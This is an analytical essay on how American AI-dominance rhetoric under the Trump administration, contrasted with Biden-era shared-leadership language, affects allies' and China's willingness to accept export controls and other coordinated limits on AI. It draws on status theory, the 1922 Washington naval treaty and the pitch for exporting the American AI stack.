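# American Rhetoric of AI Dominance and Its Reception Among Allies and Rivals

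## What American governments have said about AI leadership since 2022

Dominance language in American policy on artificial intelligence (AI) means official statements that the United States is, or must be, above all other countries in AI, and that other countries should build on its technology. It became the White House's usual language on AI in January 2025, when Donald Trump began his second term as president. Officials under his predecessor, Joe Biden, mostly used shared-leadership language, in which the United States leads together with partners who help set the rules.

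Both administrations wanted other governments to provide customers for American companies and to show restraint, above all by refusing to sell China the machines that make advanced chips. Washington cannot create coordinated limits alone, because these are restrictions on AI that several governments accept together. Diplomats and researchers disagree about whether talk of dominance makes such limits harder to get.

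### Chips, licences and the AI stack

Companies train advanced AI systems in data centres on large numbers of specialised chips. Few firms can design these chips, fewer can manufacture them, and the factories depend on equipment from a handful of suppliers. Many of the essential parts and production steps come almost entirely from the United States and its close allies, according to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). A government that can stop the sale of these goods can slow another country's work on AI, at least until that country learns to make them itself.

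The legal tool for this is the export control, a rule that requires a company to obtain a government licence before sending certain goods, software or services abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides on licences for AI chips. Under a "presumption of denial", an exporter should expect a refusal, while under case-by-case review, officials weigh each sale on its merits. The bureau moved certain AI chips bound for China from the stricter policy to the looser one on 15 January 2026, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn in *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). In December 2025, Trump had announced that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell China its second-best AI chip, the H200, in return for a payment to the US government. The Congressional Research Service's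 *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips Sold to China* (2026) records that decision.

American leverage is limited because some of those essential goods come from allies. Dutch and Japanese companies make much of the equipment that chip factories need. If their governments permit the sale, a Chinese manufacturer can buy from them what it can no longer buy from an American supplier. Trade officials call this backfilling. The United States can prevent it without anyone's consent by using the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which requires an American licence even for goods that foreign factories produce with American technology. It can also persuade allied governments to adopt matching controls.

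Chips are also the bottom layer of what officials call the AI stack, meaning everything a customer needs to run AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, counts three layers: chips, models (the trained AI systems) and applications. Fox News (2025) quoted him as saying that the United States leads in all three, and that China is catching up faster than before. Executive Order 14320 of July 2025, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), has a longer list: hardware together with data storage, cloud services and networking; data pipelines; models; security measures; and applications for particular uses such as health care or farming. The American AI stack consists of these layers when American firms supply them. A country that buys all of it gets a working system quickly, and comes to depend at every level on companies that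 are subject to American law.

### The Biden administration's small yard and high fence

Before 2018, US licensing policy let American companies across the chip supply chain sell a range of products and services in China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. These sales earned the companies revenue and helped China develop some competitive capabilities of its own.

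Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, announced a change of doctrine on 16 September 2022 in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project Global Emerging Technologies Summit* (2022). Officials had followed a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. Sullivan argued that this no longer suited the times and that the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

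Under the earlier sliding scale, the best chip that a Chinese company could buy improved as American chips improved, always some years behind. A government that wants the largest possible lead has no reason to raise that limit, so the gap widens with every new generation of chips. Sullivan also drew a lesson from the technology restrictions that Western governments had placed on Russia earlier that year. He said export controls could be not only preventative but also "a new strategic asset in the U.S. and allied toolkit" for imposing costs on adversaries. Cooperation with allies was the last of the four pillars in his strategy, after investment, talent and the protection of technology.

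William Reinsch, a trade specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, criticized the speech in *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag* as an abandonment of the long-standing policy of "higher fences around a smaller number of items", and warned that American companies might suffer most from the change. He also doubted that allies who had joined the controls on Russia in a crisis would do the same for the much longer contest with China.

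Less than four weeks later, on 12 October, Sullivan adopted the image that Reinsch thought he had given up. The Commerce Department had just restricted exports to China of advanced chips, supercomputing technology and chipmaking tools. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on the Biden-Harris Administration's National Security Strategy*, Sullivan (2022) said that think tanks had discussed a "small yard, high fence" for years, and added, "We are now implementing it." The yard is the set of controlled technologies, and the height of the fence is the strictness of the rules. Trade in everything else stays open. Medill on the Hill, a news service of Northwestern University's journalism school, traced the image to the Obama administration.

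In the same speech Sullivan said that the United States would "always seek to defend, not dominate". He had spoken of "America's technological dominance" a year earlier, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Global Emerging Technology Summit* (2021), but he was describing the 1990s and arguing that Americans had taken their advantages for granted.

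The small yard became widely known through a speech at the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, on 27 April 2023. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, Sullivan (2023) presented the chip controls as "tailored measures" aimed at "a narrow slice of technology" and at a few countries intent on challenging the United States militarily. He rejected the Chinese government's term for them, a "technology blockade". He borrowed from Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, in saying that the aim was "de-risking" and not "decoupling", or cutting economic ties. He said key allies had introduced similar controls in line with their own security concerns. He almost pleaded for allies to join the wider industrial strategy: "We want them to join us. In fact, we need them to join us."

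He came back to Brookings on 23 October 2024 with answers to his critics. One question lay behind many of the others, Sullivan reported in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution* (2024): was America now "in it for itself at the expense of everyone else"? He said no, and called the strategy "positive-sum", meaning that partners gain from it too. Then he listed four questions that officials asked before imposing a control:

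1. Is the technology foundational to national security, or likely to become so?
2. Where does the United States have a distinct advantage that competitors will try hardest to erase, and where is it behind and open to coercion?
3. Can competitors find substitutes at home or in third countries?
4. How broad and deep a coalition could Washington build around the control, and keep?

The third and fourth of these depend largely on what other governments will do. This gives the language of shared leadership some practical content, since on this account a control is worse if allies will not support it. He said the yard was small and "we're not looking to expand it needlessly", though "needlessly" leaves plenty of room for expansion. Even so, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Medill on the Hill that the tone was more moderate than two years before.

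The rhetoric hardened again the next day before a military audience. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2024), Sullivan said that American companies had given the country a lead in AI "that we want to extend". He wanted the United States to be every country's "technology partner of choice", and he closed by promising to "win the competition for the 21st century". He also said the United States would act "in lockstep with our partners", and previewed what became the diffusion rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers of access to advanced chips.

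### The Trump administration's global dominance

On 23 January 2025, three days after returning to office, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its one-sentence policy statement commits the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump gave three advisers 180 days to produce a plan for achieving this. The order does not mention allies or China. It still uses the milder word "leadership" several times, including in its title, so "dominance" did not fully replace the earlier vocabulary.

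On the same day, Trump used a stronger phrase in Executive Order 14177, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (Federal Register, 2025). He set up a panel of science advisers and declared it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In March, he asked in his *Letter to Michael Kratsios* (2025) how the country could remain the "unrivaled world leader" in critical technologies and keep its "technological supremacy".

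The plan itself, *America's AI Action Plan*, appeared on 23 July 2025. Its introduction opens by stating that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The reason it gives is that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The "unquestioned and unchallenged" line appears before the table of contents, in an epigraph attributed to Trump. The January original named quantum computing and biotechnology alongside AI, but the plan replaces those two with an ellipsis, which turns a remark about technology in general into one about AI.

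In the plan, the White House wrote that "the United States and its allies" must win the AI race, as America won the space race. But the introduction also says Washington should "ensure our allies are building on American technology", which gives allies a role closer to that of customers.

The last of the plan's three pillars, on diplomacy and security, contains most of what concerns other countries. In it, the White House argues that America leads in building data centres, in hardware performance and in models, and should turn this advantage into "an enduring global alliance" while stopping adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation. To do so, it says, America must sell the full AI stack, including standards, to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". It warns that failing to meet this demand would be "an unforced error", because those countries would turn to America's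 rivals. A government programme is to assemble and promote packages of this technology. In Executive Order 14320, signed the same day, Trump said he also wanted the world to adopt American "governance models" along with American technology, to strengthen relations with allies and "secure our continued technological dominance".

On export controls, the White House asks allies to "follow U.S. controls, and not backfill". If they supply the restricted goods anyway, it recommends using the Foreign Direct Product Rule and secondary tariffs, which are taxes on imports from countries that keep trading with the target. It prefers "plurilateral" controls, agreed among a chosen group of states, to relying solely on treaty bodies with many members.

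The White House devotes a paragraph to international organisations, under a heading about countering Chinese influence. It names bodies including the United Nations (UN), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies) and the G7 and G20 groups of large economies. It says it supports "like-minded nations working together" but that too many efforts in these bodies have called for burdensome regulation or for vague codes of conduct at odds with American values, or have let Chinese companies shape standards for surveillance. The G7's inclusion is striking because its members are the United States and six close allies, and because nine months earlier Sullivan had counted its code of conduct on AI among the Biden administration's achievements.

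### Where the two vocabularies differ, and where they meet

| | Shared-leadership language (Biden administration, 2022–2024) | Dominance language (Trump administration, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | "As large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies; a lead in AI to "extend" | "Global AI dominance", "unquestioned and unchallenged" |
| Allies | Partners whom Washington "needs", and whose support is one test of a good control | Members of "America's AI alliance", who build on American technology and follow American controls |
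| China | A competitor from which Washington withholds a narrow set of technologies, and with which it discusses AI risk | A rival in a race, and a source of unwelcome influence on international standards |
| International rules | Norms that Washington sponsors through the G7, summits and the UN | Acceptable if they favour innovation and American values; too many existing efforts do not |

The gap is widest in the rows on allies and on international rules, and narrower in the row on the aim. Sullivan's speech of September 2022 called for a lead as large as possible, which sets no upper limit, and it offered China little, because the sharing it described was with America's allies. If wording matters at all, the change in 2025 should have mattered more in Tokyo or Paris than in Beijing.

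Part of the contrast is also in tone. Michael Depp, then a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), wrote in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) that, tone aside, the plan's criticism of international bodies had "effectively been the U.S. position for some time". American officials had long been sceptical of enforceable UN rules on AI. They had also written vague codes of conduct themselves, and Depp cited their declaration on the military use of AI as an example.

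The rhetoric has not always matched the policies. The Biden administration said it would restrict only a "small yard" of technologies, but it abandoned the "sliding scale" approach of staying just a couple of generations ahead and imposed the chip controls of 2022. The Trump administration, which declared global dominance in AI its goal, agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 chip to China.

### Four kinds of limit, and who gives up what

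Matching American export controls on China burdens allies more than anything else the United States asks of them. Dutch, Japanese or South Korean officials refuse licences that they could otherwise grant, so their companies lose sales in China and their governments lose some control over their own trade policy. American firms have already lost such sales and want foreign competitors held to the same limits. Ruby Scanlon of CNAS pointed out that if those competitors can keep selling similar products, American firms lose market share and the revenue that pays for research. Emily Kilcrease, also of CNAS, observed that allies are well aware of the American threat to restrict their goods under its own rules, and suggested offering them something in exchange, such as faster licensing.

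Safety declarations are usually non-binding promises by governments that the AI developers or armed forces under their authority will follow common principles. Sullivan listed several in October 2024: the G7 code; the principles from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul, where the United States joined more than two dozen nations; and the military declaration, which more than 50 countries had endorsed. Although the signatories formally give up little, the practical burden depends on how much AI a country has to restrain, so it falls mainly on the United States, where most of the leading developers are.

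Under an agreement on AI, the United States and China would each give up some use of the technology, or disclose something about their systems, expecting the other to do the same. Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to open a dialogue on AI risk, and experts from the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024. Sullivan called the meeting a "candid and constructive initial conversation". Talks do not themselves limit AI, but it is hard to see how the two sides could agree on limits without them.

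United Nations arrangements are open to every member state. The United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed unanimously, and Sullivan noted that China co-sponsored it. Such resolutions are not binding. By working through the UN, the two strongest powers give up the privilege of settling matters between themselves, because each state in the Assembly has one vote. Middle powers, which have real economic or diplomatic weight but cannot match the United States or China in AI, have less to lose there and gain a say.

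### The question of wording

On the day the Action Plan came out, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS suspected that open talk of hierarchy would make officials in other countries less willing to accept these limits than talk of shared leadership would. "Words matter", he wrote, and he saw a tension between calling for dominance in public and wanting allies to build on American technology, when foreign governments were already anxious about depending on American cloud providers. Cameron Kerry raised a similar worry in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025). Many governments want AI sovereignty, the ability to run and govern the AI they depend on without another state's permission. Kerry argued that an all-or-nothing American offer may be harder to sell to them.

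Both men were writing mainly about sales and partnerships. Limits may work differently, because a government that accepts a limit on terms set by a country that calls itself superior may also seem to accept a lower rank among states. Or its officials may ignore the speeches and consider only the number of chips involved.

These possibilities are hard to tell apart because the dominance language coincided with changes in American trade and chip policy. Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS noted that Trump's trade policy had already led partners to ask whether they could trust the United States, and that a reversal over sales to China of another Nvidia chip, the H20, had left them unsure of American chip strategy. An ally that held back in the summer of 2025 could have been reacting to the tariffs, the H20 reversal or the word "dominance".

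In the third pillar of the Action Plan, the White House asked allies to adopt matching export controls and wanted other countries to adopt safeguards against the misuse of AI in biology, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. It proposed no new safety declaration, no undertaking with China and no UN arrangement, so other governments had no proposals of those three kinds to refuse.

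## The view that claims of dominance make limits harder to accept

The United States needs other governments to restrict their own companies, but in 2025 it was telling those governments that it intended to stay dominant over them. In his note on the White House plan, Chilukuri expected this message to be poorly received. He wrote that officials abroad had watched Washington use its economic power as a weapon in trade and expected it to do the same in digital technology. He thought partnerships that protected other countries' sovereignty would achieve more than "expecting outright dependence".

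Six days after the plan came out, the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House published a harsher criticism. *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) argues that the White House sees the rest of the world as a market that will buy its AI "top to toe" from either the United States or China. American export packages would then tie countries in, much as Microsoft Office has tied in the world's offices. The imbalance in computing power is real, as about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance is in the United States, while the European Union's planned "gigafactories" and France's own building programme may together supply 2 per cent of global computing power in 2027.

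Allies in that position have little to bargain with except their cooperation on limits, which Washington needs. Chatham House cited a Financial Times report that smugglers and dealers had moved at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced processors into China in the three months after Trump tightened controls. Tightening the controls further would require help from allies.

In *Washington's Quest for AI Dominance*, Mark Scott (2025), who writes for Tech Policy Press, said that countries that would once have jumped at such an offer, hoping for American money and expertise, now wanted to reconsider. He asked whether their officials wished to promote American "global technology dominance" at all. But most of the many reasons he gave for their wariness concerned American policy rather than rhetoric, including trade threats, unilateral decisions over Ukraine, and attacks on other democracies'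 digital rules. Some also predated the Action Plan. The Biden administration had "leaned hard" on the Netherlands and Japan over chipmaking machines, and Trump's first administration had pressed allies to drop the Chinese telecoms company Huawei.

### The critique of race rhetoric

Researchers had been worrying about a related word, "race", for years before that. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated the story of a race and an actual race as separate dangers, either of which could lead developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They also looked for other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI, to encourage collaboration.

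Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He concluded that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). One of his co-authors gives some of the evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through ordinary industries and does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks.

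Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction dangerous because it could come true. If Chinese leaders hear often enough that Washington is racing for permanent superiority, they may decide that they have to race too, as Rendall and colleagues also warn. American officials can then cite the Chinese programme as proof that they were right, and a limit that either side might have accepted earlier now looks like a trap. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), another Cambridge collection, raises the same concern. According to the summary in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the framing is powerful more because it can fulfil itself than because it is accurate.

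One problem with the argument is that if China really is not racing to superintelligence, it would give up little by accepting a mutual limit, and the main obstacle would be in Washington. Whether China is racing is also open to dispute, since the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI.

Talk of a race differs somewhat from talk of dominance, because a race could have another winner, while "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance assumes the result. Biden's officials also thought in terms of a race, at least in private. Axios reporters, quoted by Transformer, recalled that senior aides turned every background conversation to China and weighed each decision by whether it would stop Beijing from getting there first. An article in The Wire China found that Trump's administration was more sceptical about AGI than Biden's but kept the same zero-sum framing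 at the centre of its rhetoric. The critique of race talk therefore applies to both administrations and cannot explain much about what changed in 2025.

### A limit comes to mark a lower rank

The most developed account of how a speech that offends a government could lead it to refuse an agreement comes from research on status, a state's rank in the eyes of other states. A government can buy more chips or missiles, but only other governments can grant it status.

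In *Status Seekers* (2010), Deborah Larson and Alexei Shevchenko drew on the idea from social psychology that members of a lower-ranked group can try to join the group above, overtake it, or excel at something else. They applied this to China and Russia, and argued that Washington would get more help with common problems if it recognised the standing those countries wanted. Jonathan Renshon, in *Fighting for Status* (2017), used exchanges of diplomats to estimate how highly states regarded one another. He found that states ranked lower than their capabilities would suggest were more likely to start armed disputes. In *Status and the Challenge of Rising Powers* (2017), Steven Ward argues that when a country's people come to believe that the established powers will never accept them as equals, politicians who want to overturn the international order gain ground on those who want to rise within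 it.

None of these three books and articles is about AI, but the argument carries over fairly easily. Suppose a government is asked to stop selling a certain machine, or to keep its AI developers below some threshold. By itself, agreeing is ambiguous and may simply look prudent. But if the country asking has announced that it is, and will remain, above everyone else, other governments can more easily read agreement as an admission of lower rank, or the government being asked fears that they will. Agreeing could then mean losing standing as well as sales. The government may refuse, or it may ask for something that restores its rank, such as a share in running the arrangement or a right to inspect American sites.

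It is less clear which states this should affect. In Renshon's account, states compare themselves mainly with their peers, and Dutch and Japanese officials have lived with American superiority since 1945. They might mind the wording of a White House document less than a rule that ranked them below a neighbour. The Biden administration's diffusion rule created this kind of ranking by sorting countries into three tiers. China claims equal standing with the United States, so status theory implies that resistance should be strongest in Beijing, although American rhetoric in 2025 changed most towards allies.

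### Leaders pay at home for signing

A head of government also has to defend a limit to parliament, the party, the armed forces and newspapers. When Washington has publicly declared that it aims for dominance, opponents of the limit can quote that declaration and say the leader is helping a foreign power stay dominant. Supporters of restraint then have to answer that charge before they can talk about the risks of AI. Some leaders will still sign, but only in exchange for a concession they can show to the public.

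Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one meeting said that the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The remark comes from one unnamed person, and Sacks passed it on to a journalist. It also concerns a debate inside China, not a treaty. Still, it is unusual in being specifically about the plan's wording, since most foreign complaints that summer were also about tariffs and chip rules.

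Promising Americans victory in AI may also make the United States itself less willing to accept limits, whatever other countries think of its tone. The legal site Lawfare quotes Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warning that if America falls behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere". The Republican senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". A president who has told voters the same will find it awkward to sign an agreement that slows American companies. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for cooperation on AI rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

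### Listeners expect the stronger party to exploit the limit

John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) examines why weaker states accept an order led by a much stronger one. After a great war, he argues, the winner has more power than it needs, and the others fear that it will dominate or abandon them. It can calm both fears by limiting how it uses its power. It joins institutions that are hard to leave, gives the others a regular say in decisions, and forgoes some gains it could have seized. In return they accept its leadership, which is easier for it than forcing them. Ikenberry calls this strategic restraint, and his main example is the alliances and economic institutions that the United States built after 1945.

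A limit on AI can make weaker countries fear that the leader will benefit at their expense. A common ceiling on the computing power used to train models would lock in the current ranking of countries, with the United States first. Inspections would show the leader what everyone else was building. If allies stop selling chipmaking machines to China, Washington can still loosen its own rules and let American companies sell there, as it did with Nvidia's H200 chip. Weaker governments have to guess whether the leader will use such advantages, and a leader that openly wants to be "unchallenged" gives them reason to think it will.

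Some American proposals closely resemble what a suspicious listener would fear. Rendall and colleagues discuss an argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States should build a healthy lead and then use it to oversee an international safety regime. They object that he seems to assume China would not go to war to prevent this or refuse the terms afterwards. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has described an "entente strategy" in which allied countries scale up AI, restrict their rivals' access to chips, and offer authoritarian states a share of the benefits if they become democracies. Private citizens wrote these essays, which are not American policy, but an official in Beijing could reasonably read "dominance" with them in mind.

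Joshua Shifrinson (2020) similarly argues that an American strategy of blocking any peer competitor makes the United States a threat, which raises the likelihood of conflict with Beijing and may lead other states to withhold their help from Washington. But Shifrinson is writing about strategy and Ikenberry about institutions, and neither gives much weight to speeches. On Ikenberry's account, warm language should not reassure other states for long unless they have a real share in decisions. By the time Trump proclaimed dominance, Chinese officials had had more than two years of chip controls from which to judge American intentions. They may have learned little new from the word, though allies could have learned more.

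### Partners buy insurance

Governments that doubt a supplier look for alternatives, such as funding domestic companies, signing with a second supplier, or running freely downloadable models on their own machines. Chatham House noted that the European Union, India, Canada and Brazil had already made "big commitments and small moves" away from foreign technology. Scott reported renewed interest in Chinese partnerships in South Africa and Indonesia.

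This weakens limits even if nobody takes offence. A country with its own AI industry has less to lose if Washington cuts it off, so the threat of American sanctions is less effective. It also has companies that want to export and a ministry that speaks for them. Each new producer adds another government that must agree to a worldwide limit, which gives negotiators more interests to satisfy and creates more chances of a leak.

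This would take a long time to matter. Adding a fraction of 2 per cent to the world's computing power does not free a country from American suppliers, and some of the insurance can come from America. Chatham House suggested that Britain could build on the open American models the plan promised, gaining some independence without upsetting its closest ally. Janet Egan of CNAS thought Washington could regain its reputation as a "trusted and reliable technology partner" through sustained diplomacy and trade. She traced part of the damage to the diffusion rule, which came from an administration that talked of partners. Insurance may even help, because a government with its own AI has something to limit and may take more interest in how others limit theirs.

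### The battleship ratio of 1922

The best-known example of a limit that marked rank comes from a naval treaty. In November 1921, Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap thirty American capital ships (mainly battleships), built or under construction. The treaty that followed in February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain to keep 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio known as 5:5:3.

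Japan's navy had wanted 70 per cent of the American figure and got 60. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the lower number. His naval adviser, Katō Kanji, objected that a sovereign country was entitled to equality. In 1930 another treaty applied ratios to smaller warships, and the quarrel in Tokyo became bitter. A nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died of the wound the following year. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. At the talks for a replacement it demanded the same upper limit for every navy, and when the Americans and British refused, it walked out.

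In the status reading, every Japanese newspaper reader could see from the 5:5:3 ratio that the country ranked third. Japan had already failed in 1919 to get a clause on racial equality into the League of Nations covenant, and in 1924 the United States barred Japanese immigrants. Ward argues that rebuffs like these persuaded many Japanese that the Western powers would never treat them as equals, which strengthened the hardliners and weakened the men who had signed the treaty. Japan's demand for equality in 1934 fits this reading well, because Japan could not afford to match American shipyards, and ending the treaty freed the Americans to outbuild it.

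The rival explanation relies only on security. In the same treaty the three powers agreed not to add to their fortifications across much of the Pacific, so the United States could not build up strong bases in Guam or the Philippines. An American fleet would have had to fight thousands of miles from Hawaii, and a navy waiting near home might need only 60 per cent of its strength. Japan had accepted a smaller fleet in return for keeping strong American bases at a distance. By 1934 this bargain was less useful to Japan. Its seizure of Manchuria had made war with the United States more likely, and Congress had just authorised building the American fleet up to the treaty limits, which it had not yet reached. Japanese designers were also planning battleships far larger than the treaties allowed, which they hoped would make up for having fewer ships.

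Japan accepted the ratio in 1922 and rejected it twelve years later, though it marked the same rank both times, so rank alone cannot explain the change. The freeze on bases explains the acceptance very well, while status better explains the demand for formal equality. A government may therefore accept a visibly inferior position if it gets something substantial in return, though its opponents can still exploit the resentment. The example supports the argument about wording less than it seems to, because the inferiority was in the treaty's terms, which Hughes had introduced in a very generous opening speech.

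### What could prove the view wrong

The space race, the White House's favourite comparison, fits poorly with this view. Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* describes the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union as a source of both landmark achievements and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. President Kennedy had said in 1962 that America could help decide whether space would be peaceful only if it held "a position of pre-eminence". Yet both sides signed the treaty, which banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit, while the race to the Moon was still unfinished. The ban applied to them equally, and neither had to admit being second. Talk of pre-eminence therefore does not rule out an agreement. At most, it increases the concessions needed to reach one or makes unequal terms harder to accept.

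If it does raise the price, several things should have followed after January 2025:

- When Washington proposed a text comparable to an earlier one, fewer of the earlier supporters should have signed, or they should have insisted on weaker terms. The Biden administration's declaration on military AI gives a baseline.
- A similar text from a less powerful sponsor should have done better than an American one.
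- Governments that did sign should have asked for more signs of equal standing, such as joint chairs or mutual inspection, even where these had no commercial value.
- Opponents of an agreement in allied parliaments or in the Chinese policy debate should have quoted the American language, and officials should have mentioned it as an obstacle.

Reactions to a text that Washington never offered, or would not sign itself, do not test this view. If support fell only when tariffs or chip rules changed, those policies are more likely than the rhetoric to be the cause. Only experiments can vary the words while holding everything else constant. The strongest evidence against the view would be allies tightening their export controls without new threats or payments, or China accepting a real mutual limit, while American officials kept talking about dominance.

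## The view that open dominance attracts followers

Trump's officials expected open claims of dominance to attract other governments, the opposite of what Chilukuri feared. They believed that governments want the best technology and want to be on the winning side, so a country that openly says it is ahead gives them a reason to join early. They made this argument in several speeches, most of them to foreign audiences.

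### The pitch, from Paris to New Delhi

Vice President J.D. Vance gave the earliest version of this view in Paris on 11 February 2025, at the third AI summit in the series that began at Bletchley. Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He promised that American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide and that the United States would be the "partner of choice" for foreign countries. Sullivan had used almost the same phrase less than four months before. But Vance also said that the most powerful systems would be built in America with chips designed and made there. He added that other countries were welcome to copy America's light regulation "if it makes sense for your nations".

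Vance attached warnings to the invitation. He said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He also told European governments that working with authoritarian states on AI would mean "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", as quoted in NBC News's *Vance warns against 'tightening the screws' on AI in rebuff of Europe*. AP's *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation* (2025) summed up his message as room for everyone "on the Trump train", with no regrets about those left behind. The free-market R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* was much more favorable, praising Vance for rejecting Europe's precautionary approach to regulation.

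Kratsios (2025) made the pitch in Asia two weeks after the Action Plan came out. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, he told ministers from the Pacific Rim economies in Incheon, South Korea, that "American AI is open for business." He said they could follow Europe into "fear and overregulation" and fall behind, or "take our offered handshake and make a deal". He argued that rival AI systems were built on American models and discoveries, so America's competitors were "still only following". He said the next breakthroughs would also be built on American technology, and countries would want the infrastructure in place beforehand.

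In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure that year. Vance had estimated in Paris that total spending on AI would be roughly the same in 2028. Kratsios added that a billion people used the leading American platforms, more than three-quarters of them outside the United States.

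David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser in 2025, defined victory as market share. America would win if most of the world ran on American chips and models in a few years, and lose if it ran on Huawei's chips and Chinese models. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, has used softer language. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reported that he promoted a shared international commitment on the future of AI. Helberg's department runs Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain coalition, whose vocabulary is closer to Sullivan's than to Trump's. Because the administration has not relied on talk of dominance everywhere, it is harder to credit that talk when a partner signs an agreement.

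### Why followers should come

The argument rests on the Action Plan's claim that the largest ecosystem sets the world's standards. Programmers write software for the chips and models that most customers already have. Each new application makes those chips and models more useful, and engineers learn to use them, so a customer who switches has to rewrite software and retrain staff. Over time, American technology becomes the standard without a treaty. The sales also pay for American research and deny the same revenue to Chinese companies. OpenAI wrote in comments to the Commerce Department that America "must shape the tech stacks on which AI runs around the world", as quoted in Axios' *Trump's CTO pushes plan to take U.S. AI abroad* (2026). The senator who opened a hearing with Kratsios wanted AI to spread "within a US led technology ecosystem", according to Tech Policy Press' *White House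 Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies*.

It is easy to see how this would produce commercial influence, but coordinated limits require another step. A country whose data centres run on American chips needs American licences for the next generation, so Washington can set conditions. The country's officials may also come to see Chinese access to such chips as a threat to a system they belong to. This is a weaker basis for coordination, because customers don't usually mind who else buys the product.

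Supporters also think a clear lead deters rivals. The political scientist William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that the United States was so far ahead in overall power after the Cold War that other states would see no point in balancing against it. In AI, this deterrence is not obvious. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, describes several recent Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) as competing near the frontier and spreading globally.

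On this view, openly admitting self-interest also makes the American offer more believable than claiming to do other countries a favour. In Incheon, Kratsios called the administration "unapologetically America First" and said it wanted what was best for Americans "above all", then told the ministers he knew they wanted the best for their own countries. In New Delhi, he reminded his hosts that the Biden administration's diffusion rule had put India in "a supposed second tier".

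This is a decent argument about sales, but it gives buyers less reassurance about supply. Officials who say that their own people come first also imply that foreign buyers would come second if chips ran short or interests diverged.

### What is in a package, and who pays

Through the American AI Exports Program, the administration is trying to turn the pitch into contracts. Under Trump's July 2025 order, printed in the Federal Register, company-led consortia put together export packages, and the Commerce Department chooses which to support. Each package must cover the whole AI stack, from chips and data centres to applications. The companies must also name the countries they want to sell to, explain who will build, own and operate the data centres, and list the federal help they want.

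The Commerce Department added detailed terms in its 2026 call for proposals. As GPPi explains, at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value should be American-made, and the models should come from American-owned and American-controlled companies. No consortium may use a Chinese open-weight model. A foreign company can join, but it can be the main supplier of chips or models only in its home country, and only with a special exemption as a "national champion". The French company Mistral could therefore provide the models for a package sold in France, with American firms supplying the other layers.

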